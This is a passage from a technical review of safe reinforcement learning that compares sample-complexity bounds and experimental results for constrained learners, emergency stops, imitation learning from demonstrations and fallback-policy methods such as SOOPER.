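A factor of 160 is too large to call "nearly no" extra sampling. Huang and colleagues claim that the bound matches the best unconstrained result "up to some constant factors", and they count the margins among the constants. This is correct in that the bound grows with H, S, A and 1/ε exactly as it does without safety constraints. But the slack ζ cannot exceed the limit of 0.10, so the factor 1/ζ² is at least 100 however good the baseline is.

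SWEET's main advantage is that a poor baseline matters little when ε is small. Suppose the baseline's margin is only 0.008, while an undiscovered safer policy keeps ζ at 0.08. If only exploration has to be safe, the factor rises from about 160 to 400 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.001 it is back to about 160, because the main term has grown a hundredfold and the κ term has not.

This advantage disappears in the version of SWEET for tasks with very many states. There the learner has to discover useful features of the states, so it takes random actions at two steps of each episode, with probability κ/6 at each. These actions may be dangerous, so the algorithm uses part of the baseline margin to cover their risk. With κ = 0.08, each step has a 1.3 per cent chance of being random, and both are random in only about one episode in 5,600. The main term of the bound therefore gains a factor of 1/κ², which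 remains as ε shrinks.

### Why both sides can be right

If the cost per step is at most 1, as for OptPess-LP, SWEET's factor of 1/ζ² becomes (H/ζ)². Both results then multiply the leading term by the square of the ratio of the horizon to a margin. Liu, Zhou and colleagues present this factor as a penalty for staying safe, while Huang and colleagues treat it as a constant.

| Method | What the learner knows beforehand | What the bound measures | Episodes or samples compared with the less restricted method, for small ε |
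|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | baseline and its cost | reward lost while learning | (H/κ)² times |
| LB-SGD | safe starting policy and its margin | samples to a near-best final policy | 1/ε² times |
| SWEET, only exploration safe | baseline, its margin, all costs | episodes to a model fit for any reward | (H/ζ)² times |

The methods also have different baselines. A reward-free learner has to model every policy, with or without a safety limit, and its unconstrained bound is S times the bound for learning a single known reward, or 1,000 times with 1,000 states. Safety adds comparatively little to a task that already requires so much data. A team with one fixed goal needs to know how much data safety adds when learning a single reward, which SWEET's theorem does not cover.

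SWEET also ignores the reward that the learner earns while exploring. It can run the baseline for thousands of episodes and count only the episodes, whereas the regret of OptPess-LP includes all the reward lost in that time. SWEET is also given the cost of each action in each state in advance. If the designers don't know which states are harmful, the learner has to estimate costs from its own observations, as OptPess-LP does.

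All of these guarantees limit the *expected* cost, and they require a positive margin. The blend in SWEET's proof works because a limit on expected cost allows rare visits to dangerous states. A limit of zero crashes leaves no margin, so the blend cannot include any share of a risky policy, and the theorem does not apply.

### When a limit makes learning easier

A constraint can also reduce the learner's work. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, study limits on the average cost of each action. An action counts as safe if its average cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to still offers a safe way to continue. The learner then has to compare only the policies that use safe actions, and those policies may be more predictable than the rest.

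If a route earns a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the learner needs about 384 runs to estimate its average reward to within 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence. It needs only one run for a route that always earns the same reward. If the risk limit forbids the unpredictable route, the learner can skip those 384 runs.

Zuo and colleagues construct families of tasks that have the same rewards and effects of actions, and differ only in their costs. Each random branch that stays permitted adds 1/4 to the variance of the total reward. A 100-step task can have up to 50 such branches, so the costs alone can change the variance from 12.5 to zero. At zero variance, their algorithm's regret on a fixed task grows only with powers of the logarithm of K, instead of with the square root of K.

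However, the learner can skip the dangerous branches only after it has identified them. Zuo and colleagues give each unsafe action a difficulty proportional to the number of tries needed to recognise it. If the action's average cost c is above the step limit b, its difficulty is 1/(c − b)². Under a limit of 0.5, an action with an average cost of 0.6 has a difficulty of 100, and one with an average cost of 0.51 has a difficulty of 10,000.

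Some actions are harmless in themselves but occasionally lead to a state from which every continuation is unsafe. The difficulty of such an action is the difficulty of recognising that state divided by the probability of reaching it. If the state has a difficulty of 100 and the action leads there once in a thousand tries, the action's difficulty is 100,000. Such a rare transition adds almost nothing to the variance of the reward, so a task can be very predictable and still need a lot of data to make safe.

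Only unsafe actions that the learner could face while following a safe policy add to the total. Unsafe actions deeper inside a forbidden area don't count, because no safe policy reaches them. For the rest, Zuo and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that no algorithm can avoid using samples to identify them on the hardest tasks, even when safe policies have no variance.

The learner in this analysis has no known safe policy and may break the limit during training. It learns which actions are unsafe by taking them, so the tries in these examples include violations. The result therefore does not show that safe data collection is easier than unrestricted collection. It does suggest that designers can reduce the number of tries by listing dangerous actions in advance, because the learner then does not have to identify those actions or measure the branches that follow them.

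### Actions the learner never tests

Limits on individual actions can also permanently prevent an agent from collecting some data. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023), a simulated agent has to cross a narrow, slippery bridge on a 400-cell grid. It can move in four directions or stay, but with 4 per cent probability it slips and moves in a different way at random. It can see unsafe cells up to two steps away, and entering one ends the episode.

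The agent counts where each action has led from each cell and adds these counts to a starting belief that the designers supply. It uses the totals to estimate the chance that an action will lead to an unsafe cell within two steps, with an allowance for uncertainty. It chooses only among actions whose estimate is within the risk limit. If there are none, it takes the action with the lowest expected risk.

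Mitta and colleagues tried three starting beliefs. An agent with no information considers all five results of a move equally likely. A weakly informed agent expects the intended result 75 per cent of the time, and an accurately informed one expects it 96 per cent of the time, which is the true figure. These are the averages over ten agents:

| Starting belief | Risk limit | Episodes run | Crossings per 100 episodes | Entries into unsafe cells per 100 episodes |
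|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | 500 | 81 | 10.8 |
| none | 1% | 1,500 | 34 | 27.9 |
| weak | 33% | 500 | 85 | 6.4 |
| weak | 1% | 500 | 77 | 0.1 |
| accurate | 1% | 500 | 81 | 2.9 |
| accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 84 | 0.2 |

The stricter limit made the agent without information less safe. Near a hazard, it judged every action's risk to be above 1 per cent, so it picked an action at random. If nothing bad happened, that action now looked the safest, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. In one run that action was staying still, so the agent remained in one cell until it happened to slip off. The log filled with samples of one action in one place. Mitta and colleagues had tripled the number of episodes because the agent made so few crossings in the first 500, but more than half of the runs still did not reach a near-optimal policy.

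A milder version of the problem affects the weakly informed agent. It initially believes that a step away from an adjacent unsafe cell will end in that cell 6.25 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 1 per cent. This belief carries the weight of 16 observations, so the agent would need 84 harmless tries of the same action in the same cell to bring the expected risk down to 1 per cent. The limit rules out those tries whenever an action with a low enough estimate is available. More episodes add data about the permitted actions but do not correct the mistaken belief.

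In the five-action version, the weakly informed agent kept one cell further from the hazard, which made it safer than the accurately informed agent under the same limit, and it still crossed the bridge in most episodes. When the researchers added diagonal moves, the weakly informed agent with a 1 per cent limit crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes. It entered unsafe cells 14.5 times and ran out of steps in nearly all the other episodes. Raising the limit to 33 per cent increased the crossings to 444.7 and the unsafe entries to 38.9. Giving the agent an accurate starting belief worked better than loosening the limit. With a 0.33 per cent limit, the accurately informed agent crossed 430 times and entered unsafe cells only 2.2 times.

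Mitta and colleagues say the algorithm is working as intended when it leaves these actions untested, since some may be optimal but the agent has no acceptable way to find out. The same happens when a learner expands a safe set outwards from cells known to be safe, and the only way to a good region leads through cells it cannot certify. In both cases, the guarantee of a near-best policy can cover only what the learner can reach. Designers can often detect the problem before collecting data by comparing the limit with each action's risk under the starting belief. If an action starts at 6.25 per cent and the limit is 1 per cent, the learner will not gather the evidence to clear it, so the designers need better prior knowledge or a looser limit.

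## What experiments have measured

The bounds on safe learning apply to the hardest tasks of a given size. Experiments measure particular learners on particular tasks, nearly always in a simulator. In some experiments, a risk limit made learning faster.

### Reading the cost off an experiment

The total reward of one episode is its *return*. To find out what a risk limit costs, an experimenter can set a target return and count the samples each learner needs to reach it, or give every learner the same number of samples and compare their returns. Both comparisons leave out the violations along the way, which need a count of their own. This table is an invented example of two learners on the same task:

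| | Loose limit | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|
| Samples needed to reach a return of 80 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Return after 1 million samples | 84 | 92 |
| Crashes in 1 million samples | 2,000 | 500 |
| Crashes before reaching a return of 80 | 400 | 450 |

The learner with the loose limit reaches 80 with a third of the samples that the tight-limit learner needs, but then hardly improves. A team that needs only 80 would stop there and have slightly fewer crashes with the loose limit, even though that learner crashes almost three times as often per sample. If training runs for a million samples regardless, the tight limit gives a better policy with a quarter of the crashes.

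The target has to be a return that a safe policy can earn. If the best route runs through a forbidden zone, a constrained learner will never match an unconstrained one, however many samples it collects. The lost reward is then due to the limit itself rather than to slow learning.

Researchers also add up violations in different ways. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses the average overshoot during training, as a fraction of the permitted cost. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) sums the difference between cost and limit over all of training, and counts a negative total as zero. Suppose the limit is 25, and a learner averages a cost of 40 in the first half of training and 10 in the second. It scores 0.3 on the CRAX measure, because it was 60 per cent over the limit for half the time. It scores zero on the other measure, because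 it was as far below the limit in the second half as it was above it in the first.

### Learners with and without a constraint

Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym in 2019 with the paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In its simulated tasks, a robot (Point, Car or the four-legged Doggo) has to reach goals or press buttons among hazards, some of which move. The simulator returns cost separately from reward, so researchers can run the same learning method with and without a constraint.

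Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023), in *System III*, made this comparison with PPO and TRPO, two standard methods that improve a policy in small steps, and with the Lagrangian version of each. They ran every method with three random seeds, meaning three repetitions that differ only in their random numbers. Averaged over the three robots and two kinds of course, their results are:

| Learner | Return (scaled) | Constraint satisfaction |
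|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TRPO | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.84 |

(For PPO with Lagrangian, the paper's own summary gives 0.15 and 0.83, which does not match its detailed results.)

The constrained learners lost 40 to 50 per cent of the return and still did not fully satisfy the constraint. The comparison doesn't show how much of that return they could have recovered with more samples.

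Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, also counted failures during training. Their learner, CSC, receives only a signal that a catastrophic failure has happened, at which point the episode ends. It has no model, baseline policy or map of the hazards. Its safety critic estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure. Training raises these estimates for actions the current policy favours and lowers them for actions already in the log, so unfamiliar actions look more dangerous than they probably are.

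As in truncation, CSC redraws actions from its policy until one has a low enough estimated risk. If none of 100 draws passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks. In two, a point or a car had to cross a maze with traps. In another two, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or without pushing it out of bounds. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The limit was 0.03 failures per episode, and each method ran with four seeds. The comparison methods included an unconstrained learner, one that lost 10 units of reward for each failure, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), an established method for limiting expected cost. The team reports up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with returns comparable to or better than those of every other method,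 including the unconstrained one.

Safety may have required so few extra samples here because a failure ended the episode. A robot that falls after 50 steps earns no reward for the remaining 450, so behavior that earned more reward was mostly also safer.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also ran CSC with several different limits, a cleaner test because nothing else changed. Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower growth in reward in every task. The paper shows the slowdown in learning curves but doesn't report how many extra samples it required. Even with a limit of zero there were quite a few failures, because the safety critic has had almost no training at the start. Failure rates dropped below the limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 samples, and a real four-legged robot would have taken its worst falls in that period.

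### Getting samples back

Many safe learners are *on-policy*, meaning they use each batch of experience for one update and then discard it, because the update changes the policy that collected it. *Off-policy* methods keep experience from earlier policies and correct for the mismatch with the current one.

Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, adapted their on-policy method, TRC, to reuse old data. TRC limits the mean cost of the worst share of episodes. The off-policy version stores its last 50,000 steps and, after every 1,000 new steps, updates the policy with 5,000 of them, so it uses each sample about five times. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a recorded action, that sample counts double. The algorithm also limits how far the policy can move from the stored data, because this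 weighting becomes unreliable when the two differ a lot.

Kim and Oh compared ordinary TRC and off-policy TRC with several other methods on two walking or running tasks, three Safety Gym tasks and a simulated delivery-style robot, the Jackal, using five seeds for the simulations. Off-policy TRC had the fewest total violations during training, counted in steps, and the highest score on every task. Feeding old data into ordinary TRC without the corrections increased violations.

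The score divides total reward by one plus the number of violations. A policy that earns 20 with one violation therefore scores 10, less than a policy that earns 11 with none. This is a defensible way to rank policies, but the score can't be used to work out how many samples a learner needed to reach a given return.

Their tests of the batch size are more informative. These are averages for the Point robot over five seeds:

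| Stored steps used per update | Reward | Total violations in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 17.1 | 85,211 |
| 5,000 | 14.6 | 45,238 |
| 10,000 | 14.6 | 27,951 |

Increasing the batch size from 5,000 to 10,000 cut violations by 38 per cent with almost no loss of reward. The larger batches came from stored data, so the robot didn't have to collect more. Kim and Oh explain that a larger batch gives a more accurate direction for each update, so the learner can reduce its safety cost earlier. Increasing the batch size from 2,000 to 5,000 also removed many violations, but reduced reward by about 14 per cent.

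A learner can also save samples by collecting smaller batches when a rough estimate is good enough. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents ESPO, which computes one direction of change that would raise reward and another that would lower cost. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, improving either reward or cost makes the other worse. The learner then needs accurate estimates to balance the two, so ESPO collects a full or enlarged batch for the next update. Otherwise, it collects a smaller one.

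ESPO balances the two goals only when cost is near the limit. Well above the limit it works on cost alone, and well below it on reward alone, with small batches in both cases. Gu and colleagues tested it on five simulated robots with at least three seeds:

| Task | Samples, other methods | Samples, ESPO | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 8 million | 5.7 million | 29% |
| Walker | 8 million | 6.2 million | 22.5% |
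| Humanoid standing up | 8 million | 5.1 million | 36% |
| Hopper | 10 million | 7.3 million | 27% |
| Ant | 10 million | 7.6 million | 24% |

The 25 to 29 per cent saving in the paper's abstract matches the averages for the two benchmarks, one made up of the first three tasks and the other of the last two. ESPO's returns were higher than the other methods' on most tasks, and about equal to the best of them on the humanoid.

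These totals are the lengths of whole training runs, not the samples needed to reach a set return. A comparison method may have reached its final return long before its eight-millionth sample. It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from responding to conflict. For the humanoid and the walker, Gu and colleagues use the normal batch of 16,000 steps when the directions conflict and half that when they agree, so ESPO never collects more than the standard amount. If a fixed batch of about 10,000 steps did worse than ESPO, that would be evidence that the switching rule helps.

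On the first three tasks, the team also left the safety part off for the first 40 of the 500 updates to encourage exploration. Their saving therefore applies only to finding a safe policy and doesn't extend to staying safe during training.

### Limits that speed learning up

A limit can save samples if it keeps the learner out of states where there is little to learn. In the classic pole-balancing task, which goes back to Widrow and Smith in 1964, an episode ends when the pole tips past a fixed angle. Without that rule, the learner would spend most of its early samples with the pole lying flat.

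Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, turned this trick into a general method. They choose a set of states that a competent expert visits, and end the episode with no further reward whenever the learner leaves that set. A supervisor can end the episode by pressing an emergency stop, or a program can end it using recordings of the expert. The recordings need to show only the states, not the actions, so video may be enough.

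The stops help in two ways. The learner has fewer states to explore, and it stops spending samples on episodes that have already gone wrong. A standard bound on the regret of an unconstrained learner over T steps is, ignoring constants,

$$\sqrt{HSAT}\;+\;H^2S^2A .$$

Halving the number of states cuts the second term to a quarter of its value. It cuts the first term by 29 per cent, which is enough to halve the number of samples needed for a given average regret.

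The risk is that the stops remove a state that a good policy needs. Ainsworth and colleagues bound this loss. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the best policy under the stops earns at most

$$H\sum_{s\ \text{removed}} h(s)$$

less per episode than the expert, where h(s) is the probability that the expert visits state s at least once in an episode. For example, if episodes have 100 steps and the stops remove 50 states, each of which the expert visits once in 10,000 episodes, the loss is at most 0.5. The learner can also outperform the expert, since it is free to act differently inside the permitted set.

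This kind of loss recurs in every episode. If the stops save 1,000 units of reward during learning but reduce it by 0.5 per episode afterwards, an unrestricted learner catches up after 2,000 episodes. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest starting with stops and widening the permitted set later. This change is easy to make because a policy trained under the stops also runs without them.

The researchers tested the method on FrozenLake, a grid on which the learner slips and can fall into holes. In their version, the learner had a 1 per cent chance per step of climbing out of a hole, so a fall could waste a hundred steps. They removed the half of the states that the expert was least likely to visit, and ran two standard learning methods 100 times each. Both learned much faster and lost only a little final reward. Ten recordings of the expert were enough to choose well which states to remove. The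 paper's theorem requires far more, about 74,000 recordings for a grid of 16 cells, to guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that errors in choosing the states reduce the reward by at most a tenth of the maximum.

The stops also led to faster convergence and better final policies in HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated two-legged runner. Without stops, many learners flipped onto their backs, scooted along and never learned to run. The stops ruled out such positions. In a pendulum task, unrestricted learners began by spinning the pendulum as fast as possible. Ainsworth and colleagues ran both experiments with 48 seeds, many more than is usual in this field.

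For these two tasks, the stops were a minimum and a maximum for each state variable, which is how an engineer might write limits by hand. But Ainsworth and colleagues took the values from the best of several policies they had first trained without stops, and the reported speed-up does not count the samples used for that training. An engineer who already knows sensible limits for speed and angle would get the benefit without needing those samples.

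An emergency stop also doesn't guarantee safety, because it acts only after the machine has left the permitted set. On hardware, the boundary has to be well short of the danger, and someone may have to reset the machine after each stop. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which presents another method that relies on emergency stops, calls them a major limitation because human intervention is expensive, especially in remote or hazardous places. If a reset takes two minutes and an episode takes ten seconds, a method that needs fewer samples may not take less time.

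Barez and colleagues use limits to give the learner more feedback, not to end episodes. In their method, System III, an expert writes a logical rule, such as a minimum distance from every hazard. A neural network predicts the next state from the current state and action. At every step, the learner receives one extra unit of reward if the predicted state satisfies the rule, but it can still break the rule.

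Feedback from a rule matters most when ordinary reward is rare. In a version of pole-balancing, the researchers gave the reward only once every several steps, while a rule about the cart's position and the pole's angle provided feedback at every step. They report faster learning and safer exploration. In Safety Gym, System III reached an average scaled return of 0.75 with a constraint satisfaction of 0.95, better on both than PPO or TRPO with a Lagrangian.

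Some of System III's advantage in the Safety Gym experiments may come from a more helpful reward, so the results are weaker evidence for logical limits than they seem. The System III learner received only a reward for obeying its rule, not the task's own reward. In one button task, the rule requires the robot to stay near the right button as well as away from the hazards, so it also describes the goal. The comparison methods had no such rule. Barez and colleagues also say that System III acts safely after a small amount of interaction, but they give no sample count.

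Kim and Oh offer another possible example. In their walking task, the constraint kept the robot's centre of mass off the ground, and the unconstrained learner had the worst score. They infer that the limit helped training, which is plausible because a robot lying on the ground learns little about walking. But their score also drops with every violation, so an unconstrained learner could score badly while walking quite well.

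### Recent benchmarks

Research from 2026 shows more clearly what happens during training, though few papers report return, samples and violations together. *CRAX* comes closest to doing so. It measures learning speed by the area under the reward curve, scaled so that methods that do well early score higher. On the eight tasks at its easiest level, the method P3O had the highest average, 0.59, and learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five tasks. P3O also had the most cumulative violation on seven of the eight. On a running humanoid, its average overshoot was larger than the limit itself.

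P3O leads in speed but not in final reward. A team that looked only at final reward and cost would miss its fast start and the violations that came with it.

*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* shows why violation counts should be reported with returns, since a learner can have few violations simply because it is not achieving anything. Its algorithm ran 15,552 episodes of an eight-step task in which the best safe policy earns 1 per episode. The total regret was about 15,382, so the average reward over the run was roughly 1 per cent of the best possible. On a twelve-step version, the best reward was 0.021, yet the cumulative violation came to about 1,207. Random exploration is 81 times less likely to find the longer rewarding sequence, since each of the four additional steps requires one particular action out of three.

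*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how far into training its learner was when 90 per cent of the violations had occurred. A team planning to move from a simulator to hardware can use this figure to estimate how much training to finish before the move. In the same experiments, training on a simulated ant task with many violations took twice as long to run as with the comparison methods.

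Other recent results measure safety only when the policy is tested, not while its training data is collected. *CAPSULE* (2026) trained each method for a million steps with five seeds. On the one-legged Hopper, its own method had the fewest violations, while TRPO with a Lagrangian earned more reward but had the most violations. These counts come from ten separate test episodes after each update. A learner may take more risks while collecting data than in a test, so the number of violations in training could be much higher. The million steps also exclude the earlier data used to train the model that CAPSULE starts with.

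*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran 1,500 final tests of its method in each of 11 environments and found an average cost of at most 0.03. This is strong evidence that the finished policies are safe in those simulators, but it doesn't show how many violations occurred during training.

### Separating the limit from the algorithm

To measure how a limit affects sample use, a researcher would run one algorithm under several limits, with everything else the same, and count the samples each version needs to reach the same return. Most published comparisons change the algorithm as well. When CSC beats CPO, or ESPO beats a Lagrangian method, the difference reflects both the safety rule and a better optimiser.

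The closest measurements of how risk limits affect the number of samples needed are small parts of larger papers. Bharadhwaj and colleagues varied the limit within CSC and found that learning was slower under stricter limits. Gu and colleagues ran ESPO on a walking task with cost limits of 30 and 40. Rewards were similar, but training took 63 minutes with the limit of 30 and 58 minutes with the limit of 40. They attribute the extra time to the larger number of samples needed when reward and safety conflict more. Kim and Oh compared limiting the mean cost of all episodes with limiting the mean cost of the worst eighth. The stricter measure, based on the worst eighth, gave a lower score on HalfCheetah. On the Point and Car tasks, it reduced violations while scores stayed similar. An engineer could not use any of these three papers' results to calculate how many extra samples a tighter limit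 would require.

Results from different papers are hard to combine because the limits differ. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost limit of 25 on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a related benchmark. It compares rewards only among methods that meet the limit, so a method cannot win by ignoring safety. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to 0, also on Safety Gymnasium tasks. A method designed to accumulate cost up to a limit of 25 may do badly under a limit of 0 for reasons unrelated to how efficiently it learns.

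The same task name can refer to different problems. In their Safety Gym experiments, Kim and Oh replaced the yes-or-no cost with one that rises gradually as the robot nears an obstacle, and they gave the robot the position of its goal. Both changes probably make the task easier to learn.

A few seeds can also miss most of the variation. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), a kind of shield protects the learner, using a previously trained safety policy as the backup. There were no mistakes in three training runs with one safety policy, but more than 25 with another. In the cart-and-pole task, every mistake happened while the safety policy was in control, because it had taken over too late. More runs with the good safety policy would not have revealed this problem, so a team has to repeat the whole procedure, including training the safety policy, to measure its reliability.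 In any case, three runs without a mistake are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with mistakes in up to 63 per cent of runs.

Nearly all these samples come from simulators, because collecting them on hardware would take too long. *SB-TRPO* trains for 20 million steps, which would take a vehicle 23 days of continuous driving at ten steps a second. Kim and Oh tested their policies on a real Jackal robot in a room with obstacles, where off-policy TRC completed ten episodes without a failure and CPO had one failure, but they had trained the policies entirely in simulation. The remote-controlled race car that learned with SBSRL is a rare case of constrained sampling on hardware.

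## Expert demonstrations as the alternative

Someone who already performs a task well can supply data that a constrained learner would take a long time to collect. Suppose a task takes ten steps and only one of three actions is right at each step. A learner that acts at random completes it about once in 59,000 episodes, while a single demonstration contains the whole sequence. Nearly every sample in a demonstration comes from a state that a good policy visits, so even a small data set covers those states well. Collecting demonstrations is usually no more dangerous than the expert's normal work, because nobody has to try anything new.

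The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*. A network learns to output the expert's action in each recorded state, much as an image classifier learns to output the label of each photograph. The method uses no reward, cost or threshold, and does not involve inferring the constraint the expert obeyed.

### How copying errors add up

When a classifier mislabels one photograph, the next photograph is no harder. When a copied policy makes one wrong move, it may end up in a state the expert never entered, where its next move is more likely to be wrong too. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much reward this can lose. Let e be the share of the expert's states in which the copy picks a different action, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. Then

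$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi_E)-H^2e ,$$

where J is the expected total reward, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the copy. One factor of H is there because the copy has H chances to make its first mistake, and the other because that mistake can lose the reward of every remaining step. With 100 steps and e = 0.001, the copy makes a mistake in up to 10 per cent of episodes and loses up to 100 units each time, for an average loss of up to 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average loss would be 0.1.

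The same argument covers cost. If the expert never incurs any, the copy can still average up to 10 units per episode.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger as a remedy. The copy operates the machine, the expert labels each state the copy reaches with the right action, and the copy trains on all the labels so far. The error rate e then refers to states that the copy visits, and the loss shrinks to about uHe, where u is the largest loss one mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road u might be 3, which gives a loss of 0.3 in the example. Beside a cliff u can be as large as H, and DAgger then gives no improvement. DAgger also gives up the main safety advantage of demonstrations, because a half-trained policy controls the machine while the expert only labels.

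The H² penalty applies less widely than this bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, consider an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, and whose policy is one of a finite set Π of candidates. The copy trains to give the recorded actions the highest possible probability. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, then after n demonstrations the copy loses at most about

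$$\frac{R\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The horizon does not appear. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals H, so the loss grows with H instead of H².

The two results are compatible because the n demonstrations contain nH samples, and a copy that uses the same rule at every step learns from all of them. Its error rate e therefore falls in proportion to 1/(nH), which cancels one H in H²e. The penalty is quadratic again if the copy needs a separate rule for each step, because each rule then has only n samples to learn from. If the expert's actions vary at random, the bound also has a term that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

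For a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95 per cent confidence, log(|Π|/δ)/n is about 1.7 per cent. Ignoring constants, this is the share of episodes in which the copy departs from the expert at any point. That rate may be low enough if the limit is on expected cost. An expert with a baseline margin κ of 10 in a task of H = 100 steps leaves room for departures in 10 per cent of episodes, and keeping them to that level takes about 170 demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed grows with H/κ, whereas the bound for learners that explore safely grows with (H/κ)².

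A limit on rare events is harder to meet. If any departure from the expert's behavior could end in a crash, meeting the stricter reading of the York requirement, about one collision in 950 missions, would take some 16,000 demonstrations. This estimate assumes a set of one million possible policies. Neural networks can represent far more, so the number needed in practice could be much higher.

### Recoveries that experts rarely record

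Suppose an expert has to recover from a skid once in 1,000 episodes. Then 10,000 demonstrations contain about ten recoveries. If each episode lasts 100 steps and each recovery takes five, that is 50 samples out of a million. A policy trained to imitate the expert can get all 50 wrong and still match the expert in 99.995 per cent of recorded states, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal that it can't recover from a skid.

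A policy that copies the expert will also need these skills more often than the expert does. If its own small errors cause a skid once in 50 episodes, it will skid 200 times in 10,000 episodes, after training on only ten examples of recovery. Recording more demonstrations of the same kind would be slow, since it would take a million to capture 1,000 recoveries.

*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) makes recoveries more common by pushing the machine towards danger while the expert controls it. The method first uses a model of the machine to calculate how close to failure it would come from each state, even under the best possible control. During each demonstration, a program adds a disturbance to the expert's command in whichever direction reduces that minimum distance. The disturbance's strength varies at random from step to step, up to a maximum the designers choose. The log pairs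 each state with the expert's command, without the disturbance, so the copy learns only the expert's corrections.

In a simulated task, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. The trained copies collided in 19 per cent of runs when the maximum push was 20 per cent of the robot's top turning rate, in 11 per cent when it was 40 per cent, and in 7 per cent when it was 60 per cent. Collision-free runs became about 6 per cent worse by the expert's own performance measure, because more of the data came from awkward positions. Random pushes of several kinds did not make the copies safer, so the direction of the push matters.

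The effect was less gradual for a simulated aircraft that had to taxi along a runway using a camera. It left the runway in 66 per cent of runs with a maximum push of 0.1, 63 per cent with 0.3 and 11 per cent with 0.5. A team that tested pushes only up to 0.3 might have concluded that the method hardly works.

Ciftci and colleagues also ran tests on a small real quadrotor. A person flew five demonstrations on two obstacle layouts, and the team then flew each trained policy five times in each of four layouts. The plain copy collided in 11 of 20 flights and the SAFE-GIL copy in none. The difference is too large to be chance, but with only 20 flights, the SAFE-GIL copy's true collision rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

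Adding a safety filter to the plain copy worked less well. In one layout it prevented every collision, but in another the quadrotor still collided in 40 per cent of flights, because the filter's model left out the delay between a command and its effect. Even when the filter prevented a collision, the copy could not get back on course, and the quadrotor swung from side to side until the filter intervened again.

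SAFE-GIL gives up some of the safety that makes demonstrations attractive. Ciftci and colleagues warn that a strong push can take the machine into states from which the expert fails to recover, and they suggest using a filter during collection as a last resort. The maximum push is in effect another hand-set risk limit, which the designers raise to get more data near dangerous states. The designers also need to know in advance which states count as failure.

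### A safe policy to fall back on

Demonstrations and constrained sampling also work together, since an expert can supply the baseline policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm built around such a policy, called the prior policy.

Before each step, SOOPER adds the cost of the episode so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the machine takes the learner's proposed action and then follows the prior policy to the end. If the total is below the limit, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise the prior policy acts. For example, suppose the limit is 15, the cost so far is 4 and the predicted remaining cost is 7. With an allowance of 5 for the model's uncertainty, the total is 16, so the prior policy acts. When additional data reduce the allowance to 3, the total is 14 and the learner's action goes ahead.

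The learner trains inside the model. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would have taken over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid a handover only where it can safely earn more on its own.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the limit on expected cost, and they bound the total reward lost during learning. The prior policy can be slow or clumsy, but the proofs assume that from every state it incurs no more expected cost than the best safe policy would.

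Experiments with mediocre priors support this. On a Safety Gym task, SOOPER started from three prior policies that differed in caution and initial reward. It reached near-optimal reward from all three and kept average cost within the limit. All three priors were cautious enough to be safe, so the test does not show what happens with an unsafe prior.

One experiment used a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three obstacles, with a prior policy from a simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled its reward and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout.

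The prior policy can also speed up learning. In another Safety Gym experiment, the team halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find, and allowed 200 episodes. Learners that started from scratch did not converge, even with a safe fallback. A learner that started from the prior policy but used a hand-written braking routine as its fallback stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Braking keeps the robot safe but provides no data along the route to the goal.

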